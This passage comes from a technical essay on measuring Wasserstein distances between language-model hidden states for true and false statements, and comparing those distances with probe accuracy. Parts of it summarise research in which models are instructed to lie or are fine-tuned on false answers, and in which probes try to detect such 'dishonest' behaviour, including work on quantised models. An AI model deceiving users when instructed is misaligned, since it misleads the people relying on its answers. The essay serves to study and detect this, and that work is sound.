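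This is why the sample was large enough to measure the total movement at nine of the twelve transitions in Pythia-160m, but the token-specific movement at only four. In Pythia-410m, Quemy could resolve only five of 24 transitions. Where it could be measured, the token-specific movement was close to optimal, except at the last transition of Pythia-160m, where the ratio was 0.86, compared with 1.00 for the artificial moves.

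More data would not have helped much. Between layers 5 and 6 of Pythia-160m, the floor was 2.9 times the token-specific movement. In a fully 16-dimensional cloud, the floor for W₂² shrinks like n^(−2/16), so reducing it to 30% of that movement would take about 80 million times as many tokens. Quemy instead compared layers further apart, where the tokens had moved more. Between layers 3 and 9, the floor was 8% of the token-specific movement, and the ratio was 0.97.

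Quemy also calculated a sliced distance from all 25,268 token types in the text. This involved no sampling, so there was no sampling floor to subtract, but the sliced distance gives only a lower bound on the ratio. At the transitions that the exact method could not resolve, this bound was between 0.18 and 0.60, too low to show whether the movement was optimal.

Most of this procedure would work for classes of statements, although the numbers would be different. Researchers could measure a floor within each class and test their method by shifting half of the true statements by a known amount. They could also separate the difference between the class means from the rest of W₂². With a few thousand statements, they might well find that the difference in means is clearly above the floor but the difference in shape is not.

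The subtraction has to use squared distances. In the Gaussian example, subtracting the squared floor from W₂² leaves about 100, which is the square of the true shift of 10. Subtracting the unsquared floor from W₂ leaves only 0.6, which is far below the true shift.

This floor doesn't apply when researchers compare the same statements before and after a change. If the hidden states stay the same, the distance is exactly 0.

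### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how large the distance would be if the labels meant nothing. We pool the statements from both classes, shuffle the labels, and assign the statements to two new groups of the original sizes. We then calculate the distance between these groups and repeat the process many times. The results form a null distribution, which we can compare with the distance for the real labels. If k of B shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

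p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

If the two classes have the same distribution, every assignment of the labels is equally likely, so p falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any variant of the distance and any sample sizes. In Hung's simulations with 500 shuffles, the false positive rate was 4.4% to 5.1%. But the test detected a real difference only 25% of the time when the points covered a square evenly and one group was shifted along both axes by 5% of the square's width. With a 10% shift, it detected the difference 83% of the time.

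Very unequal class sizes may also make a test less able to detect differences. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) guarantees this ability only when the larger sample is at most a fixed multiple of the smaller one.

The test assumes that statements are independent. If the collection contains several statements about Surat, their hidden states are probably similar, and shuffling them separately makes the null distances too small. For surveys where each person answers several questions, Hung recommends shuffling each person's answers as a group. We could likewise keep all statements about a city together where the labels allow it.

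Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, used shuffled labels to compare correct and incorrect answers. They asked ten models 200 factual questions, such as who won Wimbledon in 2020, and collected 150 answers to each question from each model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged which answers were correct. A separate small model, called a sentence encoder, then turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers. These vectors represent the text of the answers, not the hidden states of the models that wrote them.

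For each model and question, Ricco and colleagues listed the distances between all pairs of correct answers and between all pairs of incorrect ones. They calculated the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two lists, then repeated the process with the correct and incorrect labels shuffled 100 times. The average was 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones, so sampling error alone could account for a third of the measured distance. The ratio of real to shuffled distance ranged from about 2.4 for Gemma 2 9B (0.78 and 0.32) to about 4.1 for Yi 1.5 9B (1.81 and 0.44).

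The floor was high partly because the groups were small and unequal. On average, 81% of the answers were incorrect, and Ricco and colleagues excluded only cases with fewer than five answers in either group. If five of 150 answers are correct, the correct group has ten pairwise distances and the incorrect group has 10,440. Shuffling keeps the group sizes the same, so the comparison with 0.34 is fair.

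Ricco and colleagues also report that the real distance exceeded the average shuffled distance for 87.6% of questions. If the labels meant nothing, this would still happen for about half the questions, so 87.6% is not the share of differences that were statistically significant. A p-value for each question would have shown how many were.

Their distance also measures whether correct answers are more tightly grouped than incorrect ones, not how far apart the two groups of hidden states are. If the incorrect answers were an exact copy of the correct ones in another part of the space, the two lists of pairwise distances would be the same and the result would be 0.

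### What to report with a distance

The early True–False distances are hard to interpret without knowing how much the coordinates vary. Dies and colleagues reported an average per-coordinate distance of 0.14 for word definitions in the first version of their preprint. The collection has 2,469 true and 2,531 false definitions, so the formula gives a floor of 0.036 times the typical standard deviation of a coordinate. If that standard deviation is 1, the distance is about four times the floor. If it is 4, the distance is no larger than we would expect from two samples of the same class. The main text reports neither the standard deviations nor a floor, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

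A report of a Wasserstein distance between hidden states should therefore include:

- The number of statements in each class, and whether several of them concern the same city, drug or word.
- The variant of the distance, including whether it is W₁ or W₂, how many dimensions the researchers kept, and how they averaged over coordinates or models.
- The sampling floor for the same variant and the same class sizes, ideally with the typical spread of the hidden states.
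- The null distribution from shuffled labels, with the number of shuffles and the p-value. A study of sixteen models, three topics and ten pairs of classes makes 480 comparisons, of which about 24 would fall below 0.05 by chance if no class differed from any other.
- An interval for the distance, with an explanation of how the researchers calculated it.

The usual way to compute a confidence interval for the distance is the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the existing ones and recalculates the distance each time. But the existing samples already differ by chance, and Hung shows that the bootstrap reproduces this error. The resulting interval can therefore lie entirely above 0 even when both samples come from the same class. The interval is useful for showing how much the measured distance might vary, but testing whether the distance exceeds sampling error requires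 the null distribution.

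## What does the distance show that probe accuracy does not?

A linear probe's accuracy depends on the size of the gap between two classes relative to the spread within them. The Wasserstein distance depends on the absolute size of the gap, and on differences in spread and shape that a linear probe can miss. The two measures can therefore rank the same pairs of classes in opposite orders.

### Gap, spread and units

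Suppose the true and false statements form two Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions. Both have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 apart. The best boundary runs halfway between the centres, 2 standard deviations from each, so a probe can classify 97.7% of statements correctly. One cloud is a shifted copy of the other, so W₁ equals the distance between their centres, which is 4.

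The direction of the gap doesn't affect either number, but it again changes the per-coordinate distance, which is about 0.001 if the gap lies along one of the model's coordinate axes and 0.0625 if all coordinates share the gap equally. Someone who saw only the 0.001 might think the model barely distinguishes the two classes.

These values describe the full distributions. With samples of 1,400 statements per class, a probe detects the gap more easily than either distance does. A probe that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights would still classify about 96% of new statements correctly. Sampling error alone would produce an exact W₂ of about 88, and the gap would add only 0.09. Sampling error would also produce a per-coordinate distance of about 0.05, making an increase of 0.001 impossible to detect.

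Now suppose the centres are 10 apart, but the standard deviation along that direction is 20 in both classes. W₁ rises to 10. The boundary is only a quarter of a standard deviation from each centre, so accuracy falls to about 60%. For Gaussian classes that differ only by a gap Δ, with a standard deviation of σ along the gap and no correlation with other directions,

best accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ) and W₁ = Δ

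where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The spread σ appears in the first formula but not in the second.

Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Multiplying every hidden state by ten multiplies every distance by ten, a basic property that Panaretos and Zemel (2018) list in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*. Probe accuracy stays the same, because a probe with weights one tenth as large makes the same predictions. A larger distance in one model than in another might therefore only mean that the first model's hidden states are longer vectors.

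One solution is to divide the distance by the average length of the hidden states, as *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* does. This removes the units, but the distance and probe accuracy can still disagree. If the clouds in the examples lie around zero and have a variance of 1 in all other directions, the average lengths are about 64 and 67. The gap of 4 becomes 0.06 and the gap of 10 becomes 0.15, so the classes that a probe can hardly separate still look further apart. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation along it instead gives 4 and 0.5, which matches the order of the accuracies. But this requires first finding the direction of the gap, which is what a probe does.

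### After accuracy reaches 100%

Accuracy is a measure of overlap. For two equally common classes, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach, with a flat boundary or a curved one, is

best accuracy = ½ · (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the shares of the two classes that fall in any one region. Once the classes no longer overlap, TV is 1 and accuracy can't improve.

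*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which proposed W₁ as a training objective for generative models, gives the example of two distributions spread evenly along parallel line segments a distance θ apart. W₁ between them is θ. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) uses the same example to show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of overlap, is log 2 for any gap, however small, and 0 when the segments coincide. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap, since it is 100% whether the gap is 1 or 0.001, and 50% when there is no gap.

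With Gaussian clouds, the change is more gradual. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots the Jensen–Shannon divergence levelling off near log 2 as two Gaussians move apart, while W₁ remains equal to the gap. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 84.1% at a gap of 2, 97.7% at 4 and 99.997% at 8. Increasing the gap from 8 to 80 multiplies W₁ by ten but adds only about 0.003 percentage points to accuracy.

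The distance between the two classes still matters at 100% accuracy, because it limits how gradual a classifier can be. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, prove that the functions f in the dual form of W₁ act as classifiers, and that W₁ is the largest difference between the two classes' average scores that any of them can produce. Unlike accuracy, this difference depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on which side of the decision boundary each point falls.

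Classes with a small W₁ also need a steep classifier. Suppose a function gives every true statement a score of at least 1 and every false one a score of at most −1. The average scores of the two classes then differ by at least 2, so somewhere the function must have a slope of at least 2/W₁. For the two segments 0.001 apart, this is 2,000, and a tiny change in a hidden state could reverse its classification. If the segments are 10 apart, a slope of 0.2 is enough. Both probes have perfect accuracy, but the second would still classify statements correctly after much larger changes to their hidden states.

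### Shape, spread and a third class

The two Gaussian clouds described earlier are both centred on zero, but the correlation between coordinates is +0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. Their W₂ is 1.26. A logistic probe would learn weights of zero and do no better than chance, because the clouds have the same mean. Even the best flat boundary would classify only 62% of points correctly. A rule that checks whether the two coordinates have the same sign would reach 80%, so a linear probe misses much of the difference between the clouds.

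*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* uses the dual form of W₁ to explain what the distance captures beyond a difference in means. In this form, W₁ is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of a function f, where f can be any function with a slope of at most 1. If f must also be linear, the largest difference is the distance between the two means. Allowing nonlinear functions also captures differences in variance and shape.

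The paper tested whether this matters in practice by using distances between hidden states as weights when training a model to reason. Peak accuracy was higher with the Wasserstein distance than with standard training. With the cosine distance between means, which depends only on their directions, accuracy levelled off at 48.4%, compared with 48.8% for standard training. This is weak evidence that shape matters, because the 0.4-point gap is no larger than the typical variation between random seeds in the main experiments, and the cosine distance discards the lengths of the means as well as the shapes of the distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy and a simpler distance between sets of points worked nearly as well as the Wasserstein distance.

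Distances can also locate a third class relative to two others. Suppose the true statements are at (0, 0), the false ones at (10, 0) and the invented ones at (5, 0). A probe trained on true and false statements uses only the first coordinate, so it would give the invented statements a probability of one half whether they were at (5, 0) or (5, 50). Their distances to the true and false classes are both 5 in the first position and about 50 in the second, so the distances show whether the invented statements lie between the two classes or far from both.

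Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a related ambiguity in probe scores. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain about a statement, or that the probe can't distinguish statements in that part of the space. They point out that many probes measure how far a hidden state is from the decision boundary, and that converting this distance into a value between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a degree of belief. A distance between classes can show that a class is far from all the statements used to train the probe, though it isn't a degree of belief either.

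To calculate the distances, we only need to know each statement's class. A binary probe also requires us to decide which classes count as True, a decision that Dies and colleagues varied in their label perturbations. However, two distances don't fully determine a position. Invented statements at (5, −50) would be just as far from the other classes as those at (5, 50).

### How far a probe's score can move

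The dual form also connects the distance to a particular probe. Panaretos and Zemel credit it to a 1958 paper by Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Let s(h) = w · (h − μ) be the probe's score before its conversion into a probability, and let ‖w‖ be the length of its weight vector. If two hidden states are a distance r apart, their scores differ by at most ‖w‖ · r. If T contains the hidden states of the true statements before a change and T′ contains those after it, then

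|average s over T′ − average s over T| ≤ ‖w‖ · W₁(T, T′)

For example, if ‖w‖ is 0.5 and W₁(T, T′) is 0.4, the average score moves by at most 0.2. The average probability moves by at most 0.05, because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4.

The distance also limits how many true statements the old probe can reject after the change. For any positive number m,

share rejected after ≤ share scoring below m before + ‖w‖ · W₁(T, T′) / m

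Suppose 3% of the true statements scored below 2 before the change. The best coupling pairs each hidden state after the change with one from before it, and paired scores differ by at most 0.2 on average. A statement rejected after the change scores 0 or less, so the earlier state paired with it either scored below 2 or differs from it by at least 2. Because the average difference is at most 0.2, no more than 10% of pairs can differ by 2 or more. The probe can therefore reject at most 13% of the true statements after the change, and this limit includes retractions.

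These limits can be far above the actual effect. If the hidden state of every true statement moves by 100 at right angles to w, W₁ is 100 but no score changes. The distance between the means gives a tighter limit on the change in the average score than W₁. W₁ is more useful for the share of rejected statements, because that share depends on the whole distribution of scores.

The product ‖w‖ · W₁ doesn't depend on the units, because multiplying the hidden states by ten multiplies W₁ by ten and lets us divide the weights by ten. It also ranks the earlier examples in the same order as their accuracies, 97.7% and 60%. The ideal logistic probe has weights of length Δ/σ², which is 4 for the gap of 4 and 0.025 for the gap of 10. Multiplying by W₁ gives 16 and 0.25. In these examples the whole gap lies along w, so the products equal the differences between the average scores of the two classes.

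The limit applies only while the probe stays the same, so it doesn't cover retractions after a label perturbation, which come from the probe's new weights.

### Four clouds, before and after

To understand what a change in the input does to the two classes, we need the hidden states of both before and after it. Call the clouds T and F before the change, and T′ and F′ after it. To get from T′ to F′, we could go back to T, across to F, and on to F′. The direct distance can't be longer than this route, and the same argument works in the other direction, so

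|W(T′, F′) − W(T, F)| ≤ W(T, T′) + W(F, F′)

If neither class has moved far, the distance between them can't have changed much. Ding and colleagues prove this for W₂ and use it to show that small changes in hidden states change the distances between a model's answers only slightly. But both classes may have moved far without changing the distance between them, for example if they shifted by the same vector.

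The table shows how several changes would affect two round Gaussian clouds in a plane, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true statements start centered at (0, 0) and the false ones at (10, 0), so W₁(T, F) is 10. The old probe has its boundary at 5 on the horizontal axis and starts with an accuracy of almost 100%. The accuracies assume classes of equal size.

| Change | W₁(T, T′) | W₁(F, F′) | W₁(T′, F′) | Old probe | Retrained probe |
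|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move 20 to the right | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| Both classes move 20 upwards | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Both classes move to (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The classes swap places | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| The false class moves to (0, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| The horizontal standard deviation rises to 20 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 10 | 60% | 60% |

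The old probe's accuracy falls to 50% whether the classes both shift right by 20 or merge at (5, 0). Retraining restores the accuracy after the shift by moving the boundary to 25, but no boundary can separate the merged classes, even though they moved only a quarter as far. The old probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, but W₁(T′, F′) does, because it stays at 10 after the shift and falls to 0 after the merger.

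These distances don't always predict how a probe will perform. Moving both classes upwards gives the same distances as moving them to the right, but doesn't affect the old probe because the movement is parallel to its boundary. When the spread grows, W₁(T′, F′) stays at 10, yet retraining the probe doesn't help. If we shrink every vector to a tenth of its length, W₁(T′, F′) falls to 1, although a retrained probe would be as accurate as before. It therefore makes sense to report the accuracy of both the old and the retrained probe alongside the distances.

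A swap can also look like a shift of both classes in the same direction. Moving both classes 10 to the right gives the same three distances as the swap in the table, but the distance between the original true statements and the new false ones is 20 after the shift and 0 after the swap.

With real samples, W(T′, F′) would fall only to the sampling floor after a merger, not to 0.

Adarsh and colleagues collected hidden states for true and false responses, each with and without a relevant text in the prompt. They measured the angle between the true–false differences in the two conditions and compared the squared lengths of those differences. In the last layer, adding the text increased the average squared length for Llama on seven of eight datasets, with mixed results for the other three models. On geographical fact-checks, the average squared length increased in all four models, by 8% to 18%.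 In those cases, the text did not just move both responses by the same amount.

However, if the text moves both responses equally, the shift cancels out when we subtract one vector from the other. The angle is then 0 and the ratio of lengths 1, yet an old probe might fail completely. To detect such a shift, we need distances between vectors with the text and vectors without it. Adarsh and colleagues calculate two of these in an appendix, from each response with the text to the opposite response without it.

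### Whether the model uses the difference

Probe accuracy and the Wasserstein distance both depend only on the hidden states and their labels, not on how later layers process those states. Two classes could be far apart along a direction that later layers don't use, without any effect on the model's answers. A very small difference could also have a large effect on them if a later layer amplifies it.

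To find out whether a model uses a difference in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that carries a piece of information, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

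Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether small models trained to complete sequences of nested brackets use the information that a probe can decode. A linear probe could estimate from the hidden states how many brackets were open. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. But stopping the models from attending to the opening bracket that had to be closed next reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection. Further experiments suggested that the removed information plays some part in directing attention, so a model may use information that it can also do without.

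Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for true and false statements on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which they instructed to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a small number of active features out of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe's weights and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would produce fewer than one.

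Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 features, and for 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the difference in reversals was smaller, at 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The shared features therefore seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

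Like the probe, a Wasserstein distance would not distinguish features that affect the model's answer from features that don't. If two classes differ by the same amount along a feature of each kind, both differences contribute equally to the distance.

Results for other kinds of information also vary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a concept's category was linearly decodable in four models, but in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions often had little influence on the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. Low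 probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model does not use a set of hidden states.

For simple factual statements, there is direct evidence that models use at least part of the difference. Marks and Tegmark scaled a probe's direction so that adding it to the average hidden state of false statements would give the same probe score as the average for true statements. They then added it to the hidden states of false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels them "TRUE" as confidently as it does true statements. The 77% result for the difference between class means comes from this test. Adarsh and colleagues also report that moving hidden states along true–false differences reliably reversed the models' answers.

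When the added vector is the difference between the class means, the experiment applies only the part of the transport that is a shared shift, moving every hidden state by the same amount. It doesn't test whether differences in spread or shape also affect the model's answers. A further experiment could test this by computing the optimal coupling, moving each false statement's hidden state to the true one it is matched with, and checking whether the answers change more than they do under the shared shift alone.

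## What happens when the wording, the prompt or the model's weights change?

Typos, new instructions and further training all change a model's hidden states. If a probe then performs worse, the distributions for true and false statements may have merged, or both may have shifted past the probe's decision boundary while remaining separate.

How researchers test the probe determines which explanation remains possible. Many report the AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Suppose a linear probe gives two true statements scores of 3 and 4, and two false ones −3 and −2. If a new wording lowers every score by 10, the probe labels all four statements false and its accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC stays at 1 because the true statements still rank above the false ones. Shifting every hidden state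 by the same vector therefore can't lower the AUC of a linear probe trained before the change.

However, the AUC can fall without the classes merging if the gap between them rotates to a direction that the old probe doesn't use. Retraining the probe corrects for this as well. If a retrained linear probe also performs worse, the classes have become harder to separate with a flat boundary at that token and layer.

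### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes in this way. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on statements they had altered with software. Some versions contained one to five typos, or a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters. Others used the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have". The researchers also translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them, which reverses their truth values.

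Two of the three measures of truth were classifiers, a linear probe and a small neural network, each applied to the hidden state of the statement's last token. The third, P(True), was based on the probability the model assigned to each answer when asked, after six worked examples, whether the statement was correct.

Haller and colleagues used a statement's perplexity to estimate how unlike the training text it was. Perplexity is high when a model predicts the text poorly. On simple statements, all three measures had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B before any changes. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64 for P(True) and between −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the neural network's slope was −1.76.

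These slopes are useful mainly for ranking. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one is −5.30, and a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1. Comparisons between models are also uncertain. On the simple statements, the neural network's slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. A larger model usually predicts the same text better, so its perplexities may cover a narrower range, in which case the same fall in AUC gives a steeper slope. Haller and colleagues conclude that separability falls in every model, but the slope for Gemma 3 4B is no larger than its standard error.

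A flat slope can also mean that the probe was little better than chance from the start. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope on virology questions was only −0.05, but the initial AUC was just 0.59.

The drop in AUC also depended on the kind of change. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda-style word order lowered the AUC roughly in line with their effect on perplexity. Translation lowered it more, although it hardly affected perplexity. Negation left both perplexity and the AUC of retrained probes almost unchanged. Without retraining, however, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers ranked false negated sentences above true ones. These results suggest that negation rearranges the representations of true and false statements without merging them, although the studies used different layers.

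For the other changes, a shift common to both classes can't explain the fall, because Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on altered statements. The classes may instead have merged, or they may have become more spread out, which need not reduce the Wasserstein distance between them. Measuring that distance could help tell these cases apart.

The information might also have moved to another layer or word position. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, and Yoda's word order puts a different word at the end. Some edits may also remove the fact itself, since a typo in a city's name can leave even a human reader unsure which city it is. The model's general ignorance is a less likely explanation, because the neural network's AUC fell about as steeply on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as on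 the full set.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier findings on more realistic true and false sentences, built from data tables and from models' own answers to questions. The findings held up only in part, and generalising to the model-generated statements remained difficult. These results could reflect a shift in the hidden-state distributions for true and false statements, or a merger of the two.

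### A direction that separates two fine-tuned models

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible but incorrect answers. Zolfaghari averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each text and trained a linear probe to distinguish the "honest" copy from the "dishonest" one. The probe's AUC reached at least 0.9997 in every model, at layers 1 to 3 in four of them and at layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B.

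This direction separates hidden states from two different sets of weights, so it isn't a truth direction like those in earlier sections. A probe could succeed just by detecting which copy produced a vector. To test this, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data splits unrelated to correctness. A probe told these apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the "honesty" direction, so the two signals seem largely distinct. The texts probably also contribute to the separation, because the original procedure reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84 on models without any fine-tuning.

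Zolfaghari then kept the direction fixed and reworded 106 other questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. If every question went through both copies, the sampling error in an AUC near 0.5 would be about 0.04, so some of these scores can't be distinguished from guessing.

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions. But directions learned from TruthfulQA also separated the copies on MMLU questions, which surely share less wording with TruthfulQA than its paraphrases do. The AUC on MMLU was above 0.99 in four models and 0.91 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference might have a technical cause, because Zolfaghari lost access to the original computing environment and the copies in the paraphrase experiment may have had different fine-tuning settings.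 Testing those same copies on the original wording of the 106 questions would show how much of the fall came from paraphrasing.

A shift common to both copies can't explain this result either, because it wouldn't change the AUC of a fixed linear direction. The hidden states of the two copies may now have the same distribution, or the gap between them may point in a different direction. If the distributions are the same, the Wasserstein distance between the copies on the reworded questions would fall to the level expected from sampling noise alone, but it could stay large if the gap has only changed direction.

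### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest instruction, a neutral one, and one that told the model to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%, so it mostly failed to follow the deceptive instruction.

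In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to turn the hidden states just before the answer into lists of features. For each instruction, they averaged these lists over all statements, then measured the Euclidean distance between the averages. The distance between honest and deceptive instructions peaked at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The honest and neutral averages stayed close in Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout.

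This distance shows that the hidden states moved as a whole, but not how the representations of true and false statements moved relative to each other, because each average includes both. Some of the movement may also come from the unusual task rather than from deception. One control would be to tell the model that "True" and "False" have swapped meanings, which reverses the answers without asking it to lie.

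Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's answer, and these worked well under all three instructions. The clouds are therefore unlikely to have merged completely at the layers where accuracy peaked. But each instruction had its own probe, so the clouds could have shifted in the same direction, rotated or swapped places between instructions. The researchers infer that a single boundary works for all three instructions, but to show this they would need to test a probe trained under one instruction on hidden states from the others.

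### Further training and compressed weights

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 facts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false version of the fact, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When 10% of the texts were false, the models chose the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of ambiguous answers changed much less.

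To find where the preference changed, the researchers applied the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. They then subtracted the false answer's score from the correct answer's. At layer 36, the average difference was −1.5 when half the texts were false and −7.3 when all of them were. This suggests that training reversed the preference, since we would expect an average near 0 if the hidden states had only stopped distinguishing the two answers. However, the experiment compared two answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether the distributions of hidden states for true and false statements shifted or merged.

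Churina and colleagues also compared the hidden states of models trained on clean and false texts, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether inputs with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other. It remained high across layers, which they take as evidence of a local change. But a high CKA can't rule out a large common shift or a reversal, because CKA stays at 1 if every hidden state moves by the same vector or if a mirror reflection swaps the true and false clouds.

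*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses CKA to compare hidden states from clean and altered text, and measures how their intrinsic dimension changes. Measuring intrinsic dimension would be useful alongside a Wasserstein distance, because if altered text has a higher intrinsic dimension, a sampling floor measured on clean text may be too low.

Two studies of fine-tuning measured movement more directly:

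- *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares the hidden states of entities outside the training set before and after fine-tuning. At layer 14, the average cosine distance reached about 11% with standard fine-tuning and about 5% with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The entities' neighbours also changed, so a common shift can't account for all the movement.
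- *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the distance between the average hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the paper's own method moved this average less than standard fine-tuning did on most benchmarks. The measure captures only the common shift.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studied quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of affirmative statements correctly with 16-bit weights and 95% to 97% with 4-bit weights. Two 2-bit versions scored 85% and 68%, and the weaker one scored 49% on negated statements, about the same as guessing. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still reached 97% on affirmative statements with 2-bit weights.

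Fu and colleagues probed each layer of quantised models and concluded that the models retain the distinction between true and false statements even when a deceptive prompt leads them to give false answers. This is evidence that the hidden states for true and false statements have not merged, but both sets could still have shifted in the same way if each quantised model had its own probe.

### What the existing measures can detect

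Published Wasserstein distances between hidden states before and after a change are rare. One example comes from robotics. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning a model that takes in images and text and outputs robot actions. The method penalises hidden states for drifting away from their original distribution. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate, treats the coordinates as independent Gaussians, and calculates for each layer

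drift = (‖μₜ − μ₀‖² + ‖σₜ − σ₀‖²) / d

Here 0 stands for the original model, t for a later point in training, and d for the number of coordinates. The formula gives the squared W₂ divided by d, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. It leaves out correlations between coordinates, so it would give 0 for the two correlated Gaussians in the earlier examples.

*Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a transport distance in training, to match a quantised model's distributions to target distributions. Neither method compares true and false statements.

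Most of the measures above combine all inputs, which limits what they can detect. Suppose the true and false clouds are the same size and mirror images of each other. The table shows whether each measure would change if both clouds moved by the same vector, and whether it would change if a reflection swapped them.

| Measure | Used by | Common shift | Classes trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between overall averages | *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*; Long and colleagues, with features | Yes | No |
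| CKA | Churina and colleagues; *How Perturbations Propagate* | No | No |
| Gaussian W₂ over all inputs | *AEGIS* | Yes | No |
| Average cosine distance between paired states | *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* | Usually | Usually |
| Wasserstein distance within each class | None of these studies | Yes | Yes |

Perhaps the most important change is a swap between the representations of true and false statements, but three of these measures would not detect it at all. The cosine distance would usually show that the hidden states had moved, but not that the two classes had swapped. To detect a swap, researchers need to keep the classes separate both before and after the change.

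### A test for negation

Negation makes a good test because it reverses a sentence's truth value but adds only one word. Suppose we choose 1,000 cities and write six sentences about each. Three name the right country: "The city of Surat is located in India", the same sentence with "not" before "located", and the same sentence with "indeed" there instead. The other three are identical except that they name a wrong country. We choose the wrong countries by shuffling the list of right ones, so each country appears equally often in both groups.

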